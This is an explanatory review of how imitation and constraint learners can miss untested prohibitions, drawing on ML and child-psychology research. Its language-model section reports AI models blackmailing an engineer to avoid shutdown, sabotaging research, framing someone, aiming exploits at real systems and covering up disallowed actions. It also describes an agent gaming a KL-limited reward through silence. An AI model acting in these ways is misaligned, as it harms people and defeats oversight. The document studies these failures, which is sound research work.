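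Lindner and colleagues also ask what behaviour a learner can be sure is *unsafe*, assuming every demonstrator did the best the rules allowed. Suppose there are only two drivers, one who never speeds and one who speeds 20% of the time, and the second driver's behaviour is better than the first's by the second driver's own standards. Rewards add up in the paper's model, so speeding 30% of the time would have suited the second driver even better, and it must therefore be forbidden. This reasoning extrapolates from differences between demonstrators. The couriers all make zero visits to the archive, so there is no difference to extrapolate from, and any policy that includes a visit falls into a third class, which the paper calls uncertain. CoCoRL still avoids the archive, just as it would avoid the canteen.

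### Tests in new tasks

To test directly whether a learner has picked up a prohibition that the demonstrations never tested, researchers would train it on demonstrators who lost no reward by following the rule, then change the reward so that the learner would gain by breaking it. Kim, Lindner, Zhang, Shah and their colleagues report no test that isolates this case. Kim and colleagues evaluated their robot on the same ten tasks it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues kept the same rewards, and Shah and colleagues compared the learned constraints with the true ones without setting a new task. Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints transfer to agents with different bodies or rewards, but a new reward tests the archive rule only if it gives the agent a reason to enter the archive.

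Lindner and colleagues came closest to testing this. In 100 random grid worlds of 100 cells each, they limited how often an agent could visit ten of the cells. They collected demonstrations with one set of 20 goal cells, then drew new goals. With the new goals, their method, CoCoRL, stayed within the limits, while three methods that learned penalties did not. Some restricted cells that were useless to the demonstrators may well have become useful under the new goals, but the results do not separate these cases.

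The result is little evidence that CoCoRL had learned which cells were limited. In these grids, the best mixture of demonstrated policies is always a single one of them, so a baseline that picked whichever demonstrated policy scored best on the new goals did exactly as well as CoCoRL. Both were safe because they repeated demonstrated behaviour that obeyed the limits, and repeating it would be equally safe under a rule that the demonstrations had not tested at all.

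In a second test, CoCoRL learned from simulated drivers who turned left or right at a junction, and CoCoRL then had to drive straight through. It drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. The rules limited speeding, following too closely, collisions and leaving the road. A driver in a hurry can gain from speeding while turning as well as while going straight, so the demonstrators could probably have gained from breaking at least that rule.

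The researchers also helped CoCoRL considerably by selecting the features that mattered, which allowed it to distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. They described each driver by nine features, including how often the driver went straight on, but built the hull from only the four that the rules were about. Nobody in the demonstrations went straight on, so every point in a hull built from all nine features would have had a zero for going straight, and CoCoRL would have ruled out the new task.

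A learner that misses an untested prohibition can still match the demonstrator on reward and violations, the two usual measures, in the training tasks, as in Yue and colleagues' grid worlds. Adding new tasks helps only if enough of them test the rule. If one errand in 500 requires a file from the archive, a learner that enters the archive on each such errand breaks the rule on only 0.2% of errands. Kim and colleagues' guarantee for new tasks also holds only on average, over tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a learner can satisfy it while missing a rule that rarely matters.

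Comparing the learned constraint with the true one is more revealing. In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues divided the area that both constraints forbade by the area that at least one of them forbade, so a perfect match would score 1. Their method averaged 0.71, and ICSDICE averaged 0.43. A missed cell lowers this score even if entering it would never help a robot. But the score doesn't show whether the learner missed cells that demonstrators had a reason to enter but avoided, or cells they had no reason to enter. Researchers know the true rules in a simulation, so they could work out which violations would have helped in the training tasks and report the two kinds of error separately.

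## Experiments with imitators in situations their demonstrations did not cover

A constraint learner that has missed the rule against entering the archive will go in as soon as an errand makes it worthwhile. A program that only copies the courier has no more evidence about the rule, but it usually stays out because the courier never went in. It stays out of the canteen for the same reason.

This protection covers every rule at once. If the imitator does something the courier would not have done on at most 1% of trips, it breaks rules on at most 1% of trips, because the courier breaks none. This holds however many rules the hospital has and whether or not anyone has written them down. The program does not need to represent the archive rule internally. The simplest method compared with CoCoRL, which repeated the best demonstrated policy, stayed safe in the same way.

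The protection lasts only while the errands resemble the recorded ones and the program keeps copying its demonstrators. Engineers usually want a program that can handle new situations and outperform its demonstrators, so they tend to give up both conditions.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

An imitator can reach a new situation through its own mistakes, even if the hospital never changes. Researchers use the term *covariate shift* for the resulting mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations it trained on and the ones its own actions lead to.

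Suppose a program trained by behaviour cloning picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is somewhere the demonstrator might have been. In the worst case, one wrong action takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the informal calculation. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps of a task with $T$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is

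$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2 \quad \text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small.}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a 100-step task has about 4.9 wrong steps on average, and a 200-step task has about 18.8, nearly four times as many.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general version. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost, then

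$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

The quadratic growth is real for some tasks, so no proof can remove it from the bound in general.

These formulas count departures from the demonstrator's behaviour, most of which break no rule. But in the 100-step example, about one trip in ten contains an error, and after the error, the imitator has no recorded behaviour to copy that would keep it out of the archive.

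Many tasks are easier than the worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that if the program can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, enough data can bring $\varepsilon$ to zero. It finds that the benchmarks then common in research were all of this kind and that plain cloning solved them. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how an imitator will behave after a mistake.

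### Asking the demonstrator what to do after a mistake

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The program first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation it got into with the action they would have taken. The program adds these labelled situations to its data, retrains on everything, and repeats the process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still describes the method this way, as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop.

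For a program trained this way, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + u\,T\varepsilon,$$

plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the damage grows only in proportion to $T$. If some mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the improvement disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it may query the demonstrator.

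Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Plain cloning did not improve as a human expert recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off the track after 15 one-lap rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner had never been in that position and so its demonstrations did not show how to get out of it.

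DAgger fills such gaps by having the demonstrator label situations the program reaches, but these labels reveal little about untested prohibitions. Suppose the program strays into the archive while carrying a blood sample. The courier's label is "turn round and leave", which would be the same if the archive were permitted, because the sample has to go elsewhere. The program learns how to get out but has no evidence that it should not have gone in. A label could reveal the rule if the errand were to fetch a file from the archive and the courier, asked at the door, answered "keep walking". But because the demonstrator labels only situations the program reaches, the method may need a violation before it can correct one, unless a person vetoes the act first.

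### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator can also fail because it has learned the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light never comes on, because the program brakes only if the light is already on. A program that can't see the dashboard has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, and drives better.

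De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving experiment by Wang and others. A program that also received the car's recent positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove worse. It covered a distance of 145 instead of 269 and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely. In their own tests, de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action in the corner of the screen in several video games. In Pong, this lowered the program's prediction error on new demonstrations but also its score when it played.

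This failure can affect even a prohibition that the demonstrations test well. Suppose a yellow bin stands at the entrance to the isolation ward in every recording. The imitator may learn to turn away from the bin instead of the ward. Checking the imitator against more recordings will not expose the mistake, because the bin is in those too. If a cleaner moves the bin, the imitator will have learned nothing that keeps it out of the ward.

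As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one program that can act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then look for the subset that the demonstrator responds to. They either ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or try the subsets out and keep those that earn the most reward. On two simple control tasks, both methods found the true causes of the demonstrator's actions. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to earn similar rewards. In the video games, only trying the subsets out worked.

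Choosing between versions of an imitator by their reward is risky when there are prohibitions. If the reward counts only delivery time, the version that ignores the ward's entrance may score highest.

Causal confusion remains a problem in newer systems. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) calls such confusion a common problem and reduces it by using records of where human demonstrators looked. Gaze is evidence of what a person was responding to, which their actions alone may not reveal. It may help less with prohibitions that demonstrators never came near, since a courier who never has business in the archive has little reason to look at its door.

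### How reward can make a rare act nearly certain

Engineers who want an imitator to outperform its demonstrators often continue training it to maximize reward, while keeping it close to the original imitator. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that they can do this with either a fixed-weight penalty for departing from the original or a hard limit on the total departure.

Write $\pi_0(a)$ for the probability that the original imitator takes act $a$, and $A(a)$ for the extra reward that $a$ brings. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the tuned policy $\pi$ maximizes

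$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,A(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned policy from the imitator. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one act to another must bring no gain. This requires $A(a) - \lambda \log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ to have the same value for every act, which gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{A(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\, e^{A(b)/\lambda}}.$$

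Reward therefore multiplies an act's odds by a factor that grows exponentially. Suppose the imitator enters the archive once in a million choices, and every other act has an advantage of zero:

| Advantage divided by penalty weight, $A/\lambda$ | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 50% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

In the last row, $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so odds of one in a million become about 485 to 1. If the courier's new errand is to fetch a file, going into the archive saves 20 minutes, and the penalty weight is equivalent to one minute, the tuned program will almost always go in. Before tuning, the imitator stayed out only because its demonstrators did.

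If the imitator gave the act a probability of exactly zero, no reward could raise it. But training favors zero over a very small probability by almost nothing. It usually minimizes the average of $-\log \pi_0$ over the demonstrated actions, and giving the archive a probability of one in a million instead of zero raises that average by about 0.000001 per choice. Most networks also compute probabilities by exponentiating scores, so they cannot output exactly zero.

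Making the imitator much more certain creates another problem, because an overconfident imitator blocks harmless improvements along with violations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied imitators that choose continuous movements and express uncertainty as a variance. The experimenters reduced an imitator's variance while keeping its average prediction fixed. As the variance approached zero, the penalty for departing from the imitator grew very rapidly, and learning slowed or stopped.

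### Why more demonstrations don't fix the penalty

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such a penalty would restrain a very capable agent if the imitator were as good as possible. The paper's ideal imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program.

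Their proof uses an event that has never happened before, such as the hospital's fire alarm ringing. For any explanation of the courier's behaviour, there is a second one that agrees with it until the alarm rings and then predicts whatever action earns the most reward. If describing the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second explanation starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Both predict the same behaviour until the alarm rings, so no recording made before then can change that ratio. This is the two-rulebooks argument applied to a learner that predicts actions instead of inferring rules.

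When the alarm does ring, the ideal imitator must still give the reward-seeking behaviour some probability, and the tuned agent can exploit this. If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, that probability is about one in a million, and the agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour by adding a total of about 13.9 nats to the KL divergence (nats are the unit when the logarithms are natural). This increase occurs only once, so the agent can then pursue reward for as long as it runs, even if the demonstrators would never have behaved that way.

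More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer events unprecedented, which raises the complexity of the simplest one remaining (the number of bits needed to describe it). Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly, more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

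The problem arises partly because KL divergence is not symmetric. Training on demonstrations ensures that the imitator gives a reasonable probability to what the demonstrator does. The penalty then ensures that the agent does nothing to which the imitator gives too low a probability. Neither step ensures that the agent avoids what the demonstrator would never do, because the imitator may give such an act a small probability and the agent may then take it.

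No one can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model close to the best available at the time. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The agent earned reward when a second program rated the student's replies as positive, and it could depart only a fixed amount from what Mixtral would have written.

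With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher usually led to an empty reply, which the rating program scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget early on to establish the silence, and staying silent then used little more. It also changed the line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With a budget of 10 nats, it managed to stay silent only some of the time. A language model that compared pairs of transcripts chose the original Mixtral's teacher over the tuned one 89% of the time at 20 nats and 85% at 10 nats.

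A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator but moved further from the people the imitator learned from.

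The experiment tests the mechanism but not a prohibition, since silence breaks no rule. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves one step of the theory unconfirmed. In the theory, strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple *because* they are nearly optimal, whereas silence is simple whether or not it is nearly optimal.

### An imitator that asks when its explanations disagree

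Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

Suppose two explanations of the courier remain when the first errand for a file arrives. One predicts that the courier will walk to the far copy and never enter the archive. The other predicts that the courier will enter the archive 90% of the time and walk to the far copy 10%. The lower of the two probabilities is 0 for the archive and 0.1 for the far copy, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.9.

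If the set contains the true explanation, the imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Anything the demonstrator would never do therefore gets zero probability, and an agent with any finite budget also gives it zero. Engineers can bring the probability that the set always contains the true explanation as close to 1 as they want by lowering the threshold for plausibility. A lower threshold keeps more explanations in the set, which leads to more disagreement among them and more questions. An earlier theorem guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the questions become rarer.

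With this method, the imitator asks by default about anything the demonstrations leave open, so it needs a person available to answer. It asks about the canteen too, but unlike a learner that forbids everything unseen, it can find out that lunch is allowed. The exact method is impossible to compute and nobody has found a practical version, so it has no experimental results. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of explanations, but they are reluctant to rely on this where the stakes are catastrophic, because every model might omit the same possibility.

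### Refusals, reasons and principles in language models

Language models are first trained to imitate text, which contains rules as well as descriptions of conduct. A hospital handbook can state the archive rule in one line, although no number of deliveries by an ideal courier could reveal it. The proofs about demonstrations therefore don't limit a model trained on the handbook. The difficulty for such a model is whether it will follow the written rule when it acts.

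*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examines why its earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas asked them to act on their own using tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the models had fallen back on habits from their original training text, in which many fictional AIs behave badly.

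Researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved in dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
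| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprising because each of the roughly 10,000 transcripts behind it contained a tempting violation and a refusal, which is the most informative kind of demonstration for a constraint learner, and the test dilemmas were very similar. Demonstrations can contain good evidence for a prohibition and still have little effect on a program that trains on them.

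Adding reasons to the examples made a large difference. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and act transparently, then removed the instructions before training. The resulting answers refused the same violations but discussed why.

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of refusals with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the model only advised a person facing a dilemma and never faced it itself. Claude had revised each answer in this dataset to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, misbehaviour was 19%, so the result depended on the quality of the answers and not only on their being advice.

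Training on examples looked less effective in separate audits. Anthropic's automated assessment checks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations, and training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. The model trained on advice did best of those compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models, but this was harder to see because it almost never resorted to blackmail in the matched test.

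Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents explaining the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which are not demonstrations in the usual sense. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training for reward.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar approach. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs worsened its behaviour in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned ones. Differences in later training may partly explain why the two companies' results differ, because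 Anthropic tested whether the effect persisted using tasks chosen to reward harmless behaviour, which would tend to reinforce what the documents taught.

Lindsey (2026) also gives reason for caution, writing in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

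Training can generalize beyond the cases used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and compliance with attempts to bypass safety rules. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each search started from a failure that researchers had already named and could measure, so the same approach can't target a prohibition nobody has thought to test.

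### Rules that no training text contains

None of these experiments removed a prohibition from all of the model's training data. Ordinary books and news reports condemn blackmail, so Claude had already been trained on text containing that rule when Kutasov and colleagues began their work. Their results are good evidence that reasons and principles can lead a model to apply a familiar rule in a setting its safety training did not cover. They do not show whether reasons and principles can teach a model a rule that is absent from its training data.

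An experiment could test this with an invented hospital. Researchers would write a handbook explaining that patients' records are private and that staff should see them only when their work requires it, but leave out the archive rule and any story about someone obeying it. They would train a model on the handbook and a month of deliveries, then send it for a file that a courier has no need to read. If it stayed out of the archive more often than a model whose handbook lacked the privacy passage, the explanation would have taught it to stay out without the rule.

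That could succeed only for rules that follow from a reason the model has learned. Suppose the hospital also forbids couriers to use the left-hand lift on Thursdays, because of an old, unwritten agreement with the porters. If that lift has never been the quicker one for a Thursday errand, the text and recordings would be the same without the rule, and a better understanding of ethics would not help the model guess it.

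## Studies of how people learn what is forbidden

People seem to know many prohibitions that they have never seen anyone break, or even want to break. A new courier, for example, would probably hesitate before opening the door of a hospital's records archive, even after a month of following colleagues who never had a reason to go in. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about where this knowledge comes from, but most of the evidence they discuss is of a kind that recordings of lawful conduct don't contain.

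### Whether children hear enough to learn morality

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the philosopher Susan Dwyer argue that part of moral knowledge is innate. Their *poverty-of-the-stimulus* argument comes from linguistics, where some researchers have used Gold's theorem to support a similar claim about grammar. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) describes the observations behind the moral argument. People come to draw fine distinctions about the duty to rescue and unreasonable risks, and between intended harm and harm that is merely foreseen. Adults rarely explain these distinctions to children. Wright and Bartsch (2008) analysed conversations between parents and young children and found little explicit moral instruction, mostly in the form of "no!" or "don't!". Nativists conclude that children's experience contains too little evidence for what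 they end up knowing, so they must start with some of the structure.

This argument concerns the general form of moral rules. Evolution might have given people expectations about what rules are like, for example that they forbid causing harm more often than they forbid allowing it, even though it cannot have given anyone a rule about hospital archives. Such expectations would serve the same purpose as the default rules and assumptions about the shape of constraints that engineers build into constraint learners.

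The philosopher Shaun Nichols replies in *Rational Rules* (2021) that general-purpose statistical learning can produce these expectations. Joshua May writes in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) that Nichols thinks children have plenty of data, because adults state rules and point out violations. In Nichols's words, "it would be a sadistic parent who opted to use reinforcement learning" instead of stating the rule. May thinks children need both stated rules and reinforcement learning. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom list the exceptions, and children learn that white lies are acceptable partly by noticing that nobody punishes those lies.

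The two sides disagree about whether speech and correction are enough to teach children prohibitions, or whether children also need innate help. Neither side has to assume that children could learn prohibitions just by watching well-behaved adults.

### What labelled violations reveal about a rule's scope

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), studied how people decide what a rule covers. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, participants first saw sample violations, each an action that caused some outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions that caused outcomes, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent an outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single sample violation was enough for participants to read the rule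 this way.

Nichols and colleagues explain the result with the *size principle*. If one hypothesis covers only some of the cases that another covers, and every example falls within the smaller set, each example makes the smaller hypothesis more probable. May illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times, and never gets more than a five. Any of the dice could do this, but a ten-sided die would usually have produced a higher number by then. The sequence of rolls is about 460 times as likely with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one ($(10/6)^{12} \approx 460$).

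Suppose a hospital supervisor points out violations of a rule about food on the isolation ward. A trainee considers a narrow version, which forbids bringing food in, and a wide version, which also forbids leaving food that is already there. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to break the wide rule, and four of them involve bringing food in. If the supervisor picks violations at random and all $n$ examples involve bringing food in, then

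$$\frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{narrow rule})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{wide rule})} = \frac{(1/4)^n}{(1/10)^n} = 2.5^n.$$

One example favours the narrow rule by a factor of 2.5, three examples by about 16, and five by about 98. If the supervisor then reprimands someone for leaving a sandwich on the ward, the trainee can reject the narrow rule immediately. But if the supervisor notices only food that people carry through the door, the examples are equally likely under both rules, so the trainee has no reason to prefer the narrow one.

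Participants in this study already knew that someone had broken a rule and only had to work out how far the rule extended. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether people could discover a prohibition from seeing only behavior that complied with it.

When the examples are of lawful conduct, the size principle works in the opposite direction and favors broader prohibitions. The smallest set of permitted acts that fits a clean record contains only the acts in that record, so a learner who treats the record as a random sample of what is allowed will conclude that the canteen is forbidden. The same principle, applied to permitted acts, gives the factor of $1/(1-p)$ for each clean demonstration, where $p$ is the chance of a violation if the rule did not exist.

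### Learning what rules are usually like

In the food example, one labelled violation would move a trainee only from even odds to a 71% chance that the rule is narrow. Participants who needed just one example may therefore have started with a preference for narrow rules. Ayars and Nichols suggest that participants learned this preference. If most of the rules someone has met forbid only doing something, not allowing it to happen, they can form an *overhypothesis*, a general belief about what rules are like. If nine out of ten earlier rules were narrow, a trainee would start at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a narrow rule, and one example would raise the probability to about 96%.

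Overhypotheses could help with untested prohibitions because they let people use evidence about one rule to learn another. Chou and colleagues had to give their constraint learner the general shape of the forbidden region. A courier who has worked in three hospitals that all closed their archives to couriers has reason to expect the same rule in a fourth, even if the walks there are uninformative. This helps only if the courier somehow learned the earlier rules and the fourth hospital resembles the other three.

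People also have to learn whom a rule covers. In a study by Partington and colleagues, 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8 saw members of one of two unfamiliar groups break an unfamiliar rule. The adults and the 7- and 8-year-olds used the statistical evidence to decide whether the rule applied only to that group or to both. The 5- and 6-year-olds usually extended it to everyone, whatever the evidence. Both adults and children chose the inclusive rule more often than an unbiased Bayesian model predicted, so the size principle does not fully explain their judgments. Participants again saw people violating the rule, not obeying it.

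### What people assume about acts nobody mentioned

A list of rules leaves most acts unmentioned. The principle of *natural liberty* treats these acts as permitted, while the principle of *residual prohibition* treats them as forbidden. *Unspoken Rules* (2018), by Nichols and Gerald Gaus, tested whether people choose between these principles according to the kind of rules they have learned.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated one of these experiments with 80 adults and added a version with 40 more. Participants read about farm mice whose rulebook has only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. They then rated a visit to the green barn from 1 (for example, "not permissible") to 6 ("permissible").

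| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible? | Green barn forbidden? | Green barn obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The first two groups knew equally little about the green barn but reached opposite conclusions. Nichols and Gaus had predicted this from *pedagogical sampling*, the idea that learners expect a teacher to know the rules and choose informative examples.

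Even a simple version of the idea produces the effect. Suppose an older mouse names two of the closed barns at random. If only the red and yellow barns are closed, it must name those two. If the green barn is also closed, it names that pair one time in three, and if all four barns are closed, one time in six. A listener who starts with no opinion about the green and blue barns should then raise their estimate of the chance that the green barn is open from 50% to 73%. If the mouse had named two *open* barns instead, the same calculation would give a 73% chance that the green barn is closed.

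Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, found that some participants reasoned this way explicitly. One assumed that if the green barn were off limits, there would have been a rule saying so. In two of their experiments, with 114 and 49 participants, people who had learned prohibitions inferred that actions not covered by a rule were allowed, but the answers of those who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. People who had learned one rule of each kind also leaned towards thinking such actions were allowed.

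Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits open societies because it lets people explore new circumstances. That is a reason to adopt the principle when designing a moral system, but it doesn't show that an existing rulebook follows the principle. If the rulebook puts the archive off limits, a courier who explores it because nobody mentioned the archive still breaks the rule.

The inference is unusually safe in the barn story because participants knew that the rulebook had only two rules. A real supervisor's list may be incomplete. If supervisors mostly mention rules they have had to enforce, they will tend to leave out the ones nobody has wanted to break, and a trainee may conclude that whatever the list omits is allowed. But *Unspoken Rules* found that people were less inclined to assume an act was allowed when it might be harmful, so a trainee who realizes that the archive holds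 private medical records may stay out even if the list does not mention it.

Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged 4 to 6, out of a planned 120. After hearing two prohibitions, 25 of 35 thought that a mouse could go into the green barn, and older children were more likely to think so than younger ones. After hearing two permissions, 23 of 34 thought that it could not, a result just short of statistical significance. The children differed from adults when the rules were obligations. After hearing that mice have to go into the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 concluded that the green barn was not okay. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may favour strict norms or confuse what one ought to do with what one can do.

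### Children who see a rule in a single act

Some experiments come closer to learning from conduct alone. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Marco Schmidt and colleagues report that three-year-olds inferred a norm from an adult's action, although the adult had not indicated one in words or behaviour. Some children enforced the norm by objecting when someone else broke it. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello had earlier reported, in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011), that children could treat an unfamiliar action as something one can do rightly or wrongly even though no adult was teaching them.

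Descriptions of ordinary behaviour can have a similar effect. Partington and colleagues describe experiments in which Roberts and others told children about two invented groups, for example that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children aged 3 to 12 then judged that it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries, although nobody had mentioned a rule.

These children infer prohibitions without first seeing a violation. But Schmidt's 2016 experiments contained no norm to find, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules* describes children inferring norms "where adults see none". A child who treats every departure from observed behaviour as wrong would be right about the archive but wrong about the canteen, like the constraint learner that forbids everything it hasn't seen. The language models in *Reading the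 Room* made a similar mistake when they copied a group's meaningless habits along with its rule.

Children have more chances to correct such mistakes than a program that trains once on a fixed set of recordings. They can see other people do the supposedly forbidden thing without trouble, and when they object aloud, an adult can explain that it is allowed. Starting out too strict is therefore less of a problem for children than for such a program. The experiments did not test how often children abandon a norm they have invented.

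### Demonstrations meant to teach

The couriers in the recordings are doing their job, not trying to teach anyone, and people behave differently when they teach. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) presents a Bayesian model of a demonstrator who chooses actions partly for what an observer will infer from them. In two experiments, people who were teaching changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also learned better from demonstrations intended as lessons, although these algorithms are built on the assumption that the demonstrator is only performing the task.

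A lesson can reveal a prohibition that ordinary work never tests, because the teacher is trying to show what is allowed. An efficient courier making an ordinary delivery skips the archive whether or not it is open. But if an experienced courier gives a trainee a tour of all the rooms that couriers may use, the guide would probably enter an open archive, say on four tours out of five. A single tour that skips the archive then favours a ban by a factor of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, and two such tours by independent guides favour it by a factor of 25.

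The guide could also walk up to the archive door, stop, and turn back. This wastes time if the guide is only delivering a sample, but it makes sense as a way to show that the room is off limits. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *Communication in Action* that such demonstrations depend on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something, which gives meaning to pauses, repetitions and exaggerations. A trainee who did not realize the guide was teaching might think the guide had forgotten the way.

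Guides can teach only the rules they remember, and some rules are hard to act out. To demonstrate the stairwell rule, the guide would have to set off the fire alarm or pretend it was ringing, so it is easier to state the rule. Rottman (2017) notes that learning things first-hand is often difficult and sometimes impossible, so people rely on what others tell them. Rottman adds that experiments had mostly tested how such testimony affects children's moral behaviour, and that there was little evidence on how it shapes their moral beliefs.

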